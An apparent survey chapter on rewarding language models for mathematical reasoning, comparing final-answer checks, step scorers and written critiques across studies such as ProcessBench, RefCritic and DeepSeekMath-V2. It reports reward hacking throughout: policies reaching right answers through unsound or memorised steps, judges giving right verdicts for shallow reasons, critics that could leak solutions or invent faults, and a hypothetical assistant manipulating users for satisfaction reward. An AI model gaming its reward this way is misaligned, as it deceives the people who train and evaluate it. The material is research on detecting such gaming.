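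Another argument for answer checking comes from learning theory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider solutions with H steps, each of which has its own reward. One learner sees every step's reward and another sees only the total. The second learner can look for a step-reward function whose sums match the totals, then use it to fill in the missing rewards. With n solutions as data, its error in estimating the value of a new policy grows no faster than

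H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage, the largest factor by which the new policy takes any given step in a given situation more often than the policy that produced the data. Seeing only totals therefore increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. If solutions become twice as long and nothing else changes, the bound requires eight times as much data.

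This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards could cancel out, with one step too high and another too low. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same situation. If the estimates before that point were wrong by varying amounts, many of the totals would be wrong, and the learner would detect the errors.

The result rests on four assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
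- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The data cover the steps that the new policy takes.
- The current situation contains everything about the past that matters for what follows.

A language model can meet the last condition only if the situation is the entire text so far. This makes coverage much harder, because two solutions that differ in their first word never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues note that, at the token level, covering individual steps is essentially the same as covering whole solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps with four versions of each, and the versions in the data were chosen at random. C is 4 if the situation records only the step number, but 4¹⁰, or about a million, if it records the whole text.

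The first assumption matters more for flawed steps. An answer check does not add up the soundness of the steps. For example, 4 + 3×3 + 3×3 = 22 contains two unfounded steps and earns the full reward. The theorem is about how much data a learner needs to maximise the total reward. If that reward depends only on the answer, a policy can maximise it with unsound steps.

Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can derive valid step rewards from answer checks by rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success. When continuations of the alarm-clock answer succeed 75% of the time before the 3×3 step and 12.5% of the time after it, that step earns −0.625. Rewarding the chance of success itself, which Math-Shepherd's labels estimate, can produce a worse policy.

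Direct experimental support for checking final answers is thin. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), Amjith, Dusad and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems. In two early runs, the model reached 34% accuracy when rewarded only for its final answer and 31% when a language-model judge gave partial credit for intermediate steps, so they dropped the judge. Their later tests used 100 problems. If the early runs were tested on the same number, the gap was three problems, with a standard error of almost seven.

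In the main experiment, policies had to continue from a flawed first step. The untrained model solved 20% of these problems, and a model trained with ordinary answer rewards solved 19%. Including flawed openings in training raised this to 24%, while accuracy on normal problems stayed at 41%. These differences are also within the noise, but they suggest that an answer reward might teach a policy to recover from errors if training includes them.

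### How often right answers hide wrong steps

In principle, experts can easily test the premise that right answers imply right steps by reading solutions with right answers. Zheng and colleagues had experts do this for *ProcessBench*, with solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models.

| Problem set | Solutions with right answers | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
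| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose for all the models as the problems got harder, and no model stood out as especially error-prone. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the table leaves out solutions the experts never agreed on, and they found it harder to agree about flawed solutions than sound ones.

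Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. They describe mismatches between answer and reasoning as extremely rare for every model they tested. They attribute this to mathematics problems having so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one. By contrast, a judge choosing the better of two answers would be right half the time by guessing.

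The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution, while people checked every step for *ProcessBench*. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at detecting solutions that people had identified as flawed despite their right answers. But a model judge does not always report a low rate of flawed reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude examine solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with right answers.

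The solutions also differed. *ProcessBench* used open models from 2024 or earlier and balanced its sample between weaker and stronger ones. The models in the 2026 study were probably stronger, since its companion test on judging answers included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A strong model can solve most MATH problems properly, so it less often reaches a correct answer by luck.

Finally, the standards may have differed. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, while comparing a solution with a reference may miss more of these gaps. Wang, Yang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

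No study has varied these factors one at a time. The premise looks reasonable for school problems, and perhaps for strong models on MATH. The 2026 result does not extend to olympiad problems, where *ProcessBench* found errors in the reasoning behind a third to a half of the right answers. Spending more computation on each problem may not help. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that neither generating many solutions and selecting among them nor searching step by step significantly reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning.

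### What answer rewards do to the steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of the reward itself by training a 70B language model on GSM8K in several ways and having people check 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. In the table, "reranked" means an outcome reward model chose among 96 solutions to each problem. The other rows use the most common answer.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
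|---|---|---|
| Answer checking | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checking, reranked | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, reranked | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Training against an outcome reward model, reranked | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Answer checking produced almost as many right answers as imitation, but more of them came from reasoning with a wrong step. In one example, the policy had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second calculation by writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The step error rates are imprecise, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

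The last row complicates the case for doing without a learned reward model. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet using it as the reward more than halved the step errors compared with checking answers directly. Its predictions matched human labels for the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. Answer labels were therefore enough to improve the steps, but only when used to train a reward model.

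Rewarding the steps directly can also go wrong. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. For 45 of the test problems, they checked whether the reasoning was logically well formed.

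| Reward | Accuracy on the GSM8K test | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |

The step reward raised accuracy by ten points over the answer reward, which suggests that a weak model benefits from more frequent feedback. According to the abstract, it also produced more valid steps, but the paper's table shows the lowest validity of any condition. Policies trained on steps alone wrote long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory solutions. Matching a reference calculation is a crude test of a step, and a policy can pass it without a coherent argument. Each condition had only one training run, and the 40% and 22% represent 18 and 10 problems, so the ordering is tentative.

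### Miracle steps

Ye and colleagues offer a simple formula for the effect of lucky answers. If sound reasoning always succeeds and unsound reasoning succeeds with a small probability ε, the average reward is about

p + ε(1 − p)

They present the second term as a source of bias. If ε stays fixed, however, the reward still rises whenever the share of sound reasoning, p, rises, so the formula alone supports answer checking. The danger is that training can raise ε instead. With p at 50% and ε at 10%, the average reward is 0.55. If p falls to 40% while ε rises to 40%, the reward increases to 0.64, even though the reasoning is worse.

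In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a policy might reach right answers through flawed reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on answer rewards, and four annotators sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
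| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

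Of these flaws, dividing by x without a check may only be careless, but a miracle step suggests that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model answer without any working and taking its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model probably memorised some answers during pretraining, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. Recalling an answer may succeed more often than the policy's attempts to work the problem out, and Wen and colleagues' theorem obscures this kind of shortcut by averaging.

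Stronger models made such errors too. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model's right answers to them all contained flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning also appeared in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Choosing the problems this way makes these rates much higher than they would be on ordinary problems.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues built a rubric reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria that targeted the six kinds of flaw but allowed any valid method. It then used the rubrics to score a varied set of solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4B model learned to write an analysis and predict the score. This is a generative reward model, but the policy receives only the score.

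The rubric model detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a judge given the six categories but no rubric, and 0.38 for a process reward model. Still, 17.6% of the solutions the rubric model scored 10 were flawed.

Mang and colleagues then trained two policies on the same 9,000 or so problems, one with answer rewards and one with rubric rewards. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and acceptable reasoning was 26.7% with answer rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards. Rubric rewards also helped the policy find right answers, raising the chance of at least one correct answer, regardless of reasoning, from about 58% to 84%. The rubric-trained policy had fewer miracle steps (50 versus 175) and neglected preconditions (113 versus 232). It had more irrelevant errors (118 versus 67), which Mang and colleagues attribute to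 longer solutions with more opportunities for mistakes.

These gains are large, but the rubric policy also benefited from Gemini's knowledge, which the answer-trained policy did not receive. Mang and colleagues could not separate the value of the rubrics from the value of that knowledge. Gemini also judged the final solutions, although a comparison with human judgments showed no bias towards the rubric policy.

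Ye and colleagues keep the answer check and use a process reward model only to select training examples. Their method, PROF, generates extra solutions and discards the right-answer solutions with the lowest average step scores. For example, it should discard one solution to a puzzle about finding a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution gives the correct minimum of two weighings, but its first step is to weigh the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which would not balance even if all the coins were genuine.

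In a test that discarded half the right-answer solutions, PROF removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter is only moderately selective. It reduced the flawed share of the right-answer solutions from 26% to about 18%. PROF still improved both accuracy and reasoning in the paper's experiments, and it also worked with a weaker process reward model.

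### Problems without an answer to check

Answer checking doesn't work for proofs, because the statement to be proved is already known and the task is to produce the argument. A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids lucky answers by verifying every step, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean's language. In early 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues described this translation as a significant challenge. Developers can also train critics to assess proofs written in ordinary language, but these critics can make mistakes.

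Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions have reference answers, but guessing succeeds too often. Developers usually remove these questions from the training data or, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes, rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. Open-ended requests, such as a message to comfort a friend who has lost a job, have no reference answer.

In other cases a correct answer is not enough. A student needs steps that make sense, and a reader who asks a factual question may need sources before relying on the reply. Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics is a favourable case for checking final answers, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could get more reward by manipulating its users, and checking the outcome would then reinforce the manipulation.

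## Whether critics find the wrong step or only guess the verdict

Critiques can help where checking the final answer fails, on proofs and on correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, but only if they point to errors that exist. GPT-4 reached the right verdict on the alarm-clock answer but missed the arithmetic error. Other critics reach the right verdict for a false reason, or report faults in sound work. Tests of critics therefore need to measure more than the verdict. Some check whether the critic names the wrong step, and others compare its explanation with an expert's.

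### Naming the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues give a judge a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. The judge must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. It does not see the reference solution, which the human annotators had. Of the 3,400 solutions, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 are sound. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracies on flawed and on sound solutions. On nine-step solutions, a judge that picked at random among the ten possible answers would be right 10% of the time on both kinds and have an F1 of 10%.

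The table shows some of the 2024 results, averaged over the four problem sets. Each value in the F1 column is the average of four separate F1 scores, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Judge | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, writing critiques | 81.9% | 95.1% | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, writing critiques | 69.2% | 74.3% | 71.5 |
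| GPT-4o, writing critiques | 53.9% | 73.0% | 61.9 |
| Step scorer trained on human labels, 7B | 41.7% | 89.8% | 56.5 |
| Skywork process reward model, 7B | 34.4% | 56.5% | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing critiques | 11.2% | 94.1% | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writing critiques | 3.5% | 98.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, writing critiques | 37.7% | 2.8% | 5.1 |

The Skywork model was the best process reward model available at the time, but it trailed GPT-4o by almost 20 points. Its F1 fell from 70.8 on school problems to 21.0 on the hardest olympiad set. The F1 of OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, fell less, from 93.2 to 82.4.

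Small critics did worse than guessing, in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B reported an error in 97% of the sound solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B approved almost everything and found the first error in only 4% of the flawed solutions. Their F1 scores are nearly equal, so a developer who saw only F1 could not distinguish the two failures.

Writing a critique therefore does not make a model a good judge. Even a strong critic can be inconsistent. QwQ, an open reasoning model, was scored by majority vote over eight critiques of each solution. With a single critique, its F1 averages 49.1, below that of the much smaller step scorer. GPT-4o and o1-mini wrote only one critique per solution, so the comparison in the table somewhat favors the open models.

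### One base model, several judges

The 2024 results include one nearly matched comparison of the two formats. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to write critiques. It scored 56.5 when they trained it as a scalar step scorer on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 42% on flawed solutions and fell only from 94% to 90% on sound ones.

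The critic had no training in critiquing, so the apparent clear win for scores reflects training at least as much as format. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, later trained a step scorer from the same base model using only labels for whether the final answer was right, and it reached 40.2. That training closed more than half of the 37-point gap without anyone labelling a step. The two scorers learned from different solutions, though, and the developers of the 2026 scorer chose one of its settings using part of *ProcessBench*.

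Researchers have also built several judges from a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used it as a judge without having it write anything, by reading the probability it gave to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step. They then trained a step scorer from the model's own probabilities, without human labels or known answers. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model to write critiques.

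| Base model | Judge | Learned from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted critic | – | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Step scorer | Final-answer labels | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Step scorer | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Probabilities, no text | – | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Step scorer | Its own probabilities | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Prompted critic | – | 52.2 |
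| Qwen2.5-14B | *RefCritic* | A larger model's critiques, then final-answer labels | 68.0 |

The ranking reverses with the larger model. Without any training, it scored 15 points higher when it wrote critiques than when Gadetsky and colleagues used its probabilities. Voting explains little of this gap, because a single critique scored about 50. The trained critic also beat the trained scorer by almost 20 points, but it had learned from a 32B model's critiques and from known answers, which the scorer did not have. None of the researchers in this table gave a critic and a scorer the same information.

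A second version of *RefCritic*, built on a 14B model that already reasoned at length, scored 77.1, compared with 68.8 for its base model with prompting alone. Open critics of modest size have therefore surpassed GPT-4o, but not o1-mini, at locating errors. Newer proprietary models are hard to place on this scale. *GPRM* (2026), which describes a judge that analyzes each step in writing and retains its earlier verdicts, still uses GPT-4o and o1-mini as its proprietary comparison models.

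### Right verdicts for poor reasons

*ProcessBench* checks where a critic places an error but not what the critic writes about it. Two teams in 2026 examined what critics write, using HelpSteer3, a collection of preference pairs in which human experts explained their choices. The critic must choose the better of two answers, so lucky guesses are common and a right verdict is weak evidence of careful judging.

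For *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues had a language model extract the main points from the human critique and the judge's critique, leaving out minor complaints, and measure their overlap. They counted a judge's critique as flawed if the overlap, as an F1 score, was 0.5 or less. When the judge chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7B judge trained only on verdicts. In one example, a judge correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution but said that both were factually correct, while the human expert had rejected the second for its historical errors.

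A critique with low overlap may still be correct, because a judge may notice a real fault that the expert left out. To check the measure, Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 92% of them correctly when it compared their central points with the human critique, and 73% without it. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 86% and 49%. The sample is small, but it suggests that untrained models are unreliable at telling sound critiques from unsound ones without a human critique for comparison.

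*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) compares a judge's individual reasons with those of human experts. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate reasons, usually three to seven. The judge listed its five most important reasons, and another model matched the two lists one to one, so that a broad remark could not earn credit for several specific reasons. The score, "rationale consistency", is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovered.

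The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reasons humans gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency with those reasons was almost 50% lower. For example, both models picked the better answer to a prompt asking for advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3 counted the characters, found that the worse answer broke the limit, and matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini listed the better answer's emoji and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading as strengths, and matched none of the four.

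Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but the results show shortcuts, not an intention to deceive. Treating the 40% as a grade also calls for some caution, since two human experts would not list identical reasons either.

Judges also take shortcuts when they evaluate debates between models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorts judges' reasoning by whether they checked a claim or deferred to it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss checked claims when it could not rely on agreement between the debaters. Given opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it often restated or deferred to them, even when its verdict was right.

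### Training judges on their reasons

Both teams working with HelpSteer3 then rewarded judges for good reasons as well as right verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a judge 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict with a flawed critique, and a bonus if the critique also matched the human one. Most preference data has no human critiques, so they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict this reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM is itself a scalar reward model, so the system uses scalar scores to train a judge that writes critiques. They had to keep training MetaRM alongside the judge, because a frozen copy became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

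Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, without using MetaRM for the rest, worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone. With MetaRM, the 7B judge's average accuracy on seven preference tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Several scalar models with about 8 billion parameters still did better, averaging between 66% and 69%. The 32B judge averaged 73.0%, slightly above a 70B scalar model at 71.8%. The judges and scalar models have different base models and training data, so the averages show only that written critiques do not guarantee an advantage at small sizes.

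*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewards a judge by multiplying two scores. The verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reasons score higher when those that match the expert's come early in the list. The judge therefore gets no reward for a wrong verdict or for a right verdict with no matching reason. When the team rewarded reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

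| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| The same, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The judge learned to write remarks such as "Response B is more detailed", which are easy to produce and do not lower the reward. Developers therefore cannot assume that a generative reward model's explanations improve with its accuracy when training rewards only the final score. Rewarding the reasons reversed the decline, but the improvement was small on creative writing, which the training data did not cover.

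Judges that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a 30B judge scored 75.7% with the verdict reward and 82.0% with the combined reward. Its gains came mainly from programming and knowledge questions. Its accuracy on the mathematics part stayed at 82.1%, and on the mathematics part of RM-Bench it fell slightly, from 95.9% to 95.5%. A 14B judge, however, improved in mathematics on both tests. Matching human reasons may add little in mathematics once a judge can already work through the calculations.

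### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct answer

*RefCritic* judges a critique by how useful it is rather than how closely it resembles a human one. Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, keeping only those with the right verdict. They tested this critic on a 14B policy's answers to the 2025 AIME. Its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the policy judged its own answers. Yet when the policy revised its answers using the critic's advice, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

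If the test answers were right as rarely as the policy's answers usually are, a critic that wrote "incorrect" every time would have scored 85.6%, higher than the reported 80.6%. Tang and colleagues also found that critiques often reached the right verdict through superficial reasoning and gave vague advice or restated the problem.

They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with two rewards:

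R = R_judge + λ · R_refine

R_judge is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. R_refine applies only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer. The policy then uses the critique to write eight revised answers, and R_refine is the share that are correct. Suppose two critics reject the alarm-clock answer. One writes "check your multiplication", and one of the eight revisions reaches 22. The other points out that three times four rings is 12, and seven revisions reach 22. With λ at 1, the critics receive 1.125 and 1.875, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would give both 1.

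Generating eight revisions per critique takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained on verdicts alone for 600 steps before they added the second reward for 300 more.

| Training of the critic | Policy's accuracy after revision, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | 15.0% |
| Then 600 steps on verdicts | 18.5% |
| Then 300 more steps on verdicts | 19.6% |
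| Or 300 more steps on verdicts and revisions | 21.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the plain verdict reward, which is unexpected after the results on HelpSteer3. The difference may arise because a preference judge can pick the better answer from its style, while a critic judging whether a single solution to a hard problem is right often has to rework the problem. During training, the average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The revision reward added another 1.6 points, and about the same on the 2024 AIME and on olympiad problems.

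R_refine does not measure whether the critic identified the real error. A critic could ignore the solution, solve the problem itself and put its answer in the critique, and the revisions would succeed. Tang and colleagues filtered the initial training data to remove critiques that risked giving away solutions, but the reward has no such safeguard. The *ProcessBench* results provide some reassurance, because a separate model had to extract the location of the error from the critique, and the critic had never been trained on step labels.

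### Checking that the named errors exist

A proof has no final answer to revise towards, so *RefCritic*'s second reward does not carry over. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem when they built a model to write and check proofs. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

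1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert score. Shao and colleagues noticed a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary.

A verifier can give a proof the correct score while inventing faults, so a second model, the meta-verifier, checks its analysis. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, then judges whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses to train it. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented faults might earn no reward.

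The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. This is direct evidence that a critic's reasons can improve without its verdicts becoming more accurate. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so part of the rise may reflect analyses that suit this particular meta-verifier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes evaluation as circular when the judge comes from the same family that provided the reward.

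Shao and colleagues argue that checking a named fault is easier than finding one. To check the claim that 3×3 should be 3×4, a reader needs only one sentence of the alarm-clock problem. Untrained models did poorly on the 49 HelpSteer3 critiques, which conflicts with this argument, but those critiques concerned matters of preference, whereas the meta-verifier was trained on expert grades on proofs.

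This difference in difficulty allowed the labelling to be automated. The verifier writes many analyses of each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes on the faults they report. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this vote, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

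### Models judging their own work

Researchers were initially pessimistic about self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues argued that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes makes their answers worse. SELF depends on this ability, and its critic approved many wrong answers.

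Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, found one likely cause. They collected solutions to the same problems, with the same final answers, from three small models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), then had each model judge all the solutions. Half the final answers were right. The rates below for Qwen2-7B follow from the accuracy and bias reported in the paper.

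| Solutions judged by Qwen2-7B | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B's | 67% | 31% |

Qwen2-7B caught less than half as many errors in its own solutions as in Mistral's, although the final answers were identical. All three models were more likely to approve text with low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict. A model's own writing, including its mistakes, usually has low perplexity for that model. The pattern was not perfectly regular, since Mistral approved nearly everything, whoever had written it. Tian and colleagues counter the bias by giving extra weight in training to verdicts that go against it, such as rejections of predictable solutions.

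Larger reasoning models have the same problem. Tang and colleagues had QwQ-32B and two other strong models filter their own solutions before a majority vote, which helped little or made the results worse. Filtering by the smaller *RefCritic* helped in nearly every case, raising QwQ's accuracy on the 2025 AIME by 1.5 points over plain voting.

DeepSeek's proof writer had the same fault. When it wrote a proof and then assessed it, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues trained against this with the reward

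R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (quality of self-assessment)

The second term counts only if the self-assigned score is close to the verifier's and the analysis is sound. The model gets some reward for admitting an error and more for fixing it. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect scores 0, the same proof with an accurate account of its faults scores 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

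After this training, the model could distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones. When it made 32 attempts at each problem, the proofs it rated highest scored well above the average attempt. The verifier assigned those scores, but mathematicians also graded the final proofs from a larger search, giving the model 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The 2023 conclusion about self-correction therefore applies to models without special training. DeepSeek's model still needed outside feedback during training, because it learned to assess itself from a separate verifier, which had learned from experts.

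### Critics that invent faults

A critic that rejects sound work can mislead a policy as badly as one that misses errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), wrote useful critiques of code for human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured the same problem in much newer models. The test has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair has a correct module and a faulty one for the same specification. Most of the faults are real mistakes by code-writing models, and simulation confirms every label. A reviewer sees the specification and only one module of the pair.

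| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, so detection rates barely distinguish them, but false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. A comparison that reported only detection, as the original SELF experiment did, would rank GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5. The weaker reviewers misapplied rules of the language or invented requirements that were not in the specification.

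Mahmud also checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections. Two language models compared each explanation with the correct module and the failed simulation, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the models labelled as false. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of cases. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%, so almost half of its correct detections came with a wrong or vague reason. The person did not recheck the explanations that the models accepted, so the 94% may be slightly too high.

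Critiques improved verdicts only when the model wrote the critique first. Mahmud's standard format asked for the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Putting the reason first and asking the model to trace the logic raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false alarms. In tests on three models, putting the reason first alone raised accuracy by 8 points. Asking for careful tracing after the verdict tripled the length of the responses but did not improve accuracy.

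Taking a majority vote over five reviews by the same model did not help, because the five votes agreed on more than 90% of modules and the reviewers repeated the same mistakes. A policy trained with such a critic would receive the same wrong feedback each time, and the theoretical guarantees for learning from feedback do not hold under this kind of error.

A critic that rejects most solutions may still be finding real faults. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic rejected the reasoning in 181 of 195 solutions with right answers. People checked eight of the rejections and agreed with all of them. The sample is small. Even if 30% of the rejections were wrong, a sample of eight would include no wrong ones about 6% of the time. Still, the check makes it likely that most of the flaws were real, which no detection rate could show.

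A critic can raise few false alarms and still miss many wrong answers. In one pairing of Gemini models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic objected to 1 of 75 correct answers and endorsed 10 of 45 wrong ones. Current critics differ widely in which of these mistakes they tend to make, and their results depend on the task.

### A fair comparison of scores and critiques

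A decisive experiment would train three judges from the same recent base model, using the same set of solutions in which experts had marked the first error: a scalar model that scores the whole solution, a scalar model that scores each step, and a critic that writes an analysis before it names a step. Training would reward the critic for naming the step that the experts marked, without showing it critiques from a stronger model. Any advantage the critic had could not come from a teacher, whereas in SELF and *RefCritic* it could.

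The test should use new problems, with about 1,000 flawed and 1,000 sound solutions from models that did not supply the training data. Rates near 80% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, small enough to establish a difference of five points or more. Scores need a cutoff, so the researchers would use separate data to set each judge's cutoff at the same false-alarm rate, say 5%. They would then compare how many flawed solutions each judge detected and how often it identified the right step. A critic can have an adjustable cutoff too, if it writes several analyses of each solution and the researchers count how many report an error. That takes far more computing time than a single scalar pass, so the results should include the time each judge used.

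Experts would also check whether each stated error was real, without knowing which critic had written the analysis. If the critic located more errors than the step scorer at the same false-alarm rate, writing the critique would have helped it judge. If the two did equally well, critiques would still be preferable only if their explanations and corrections were accurate enough for a policy to use.

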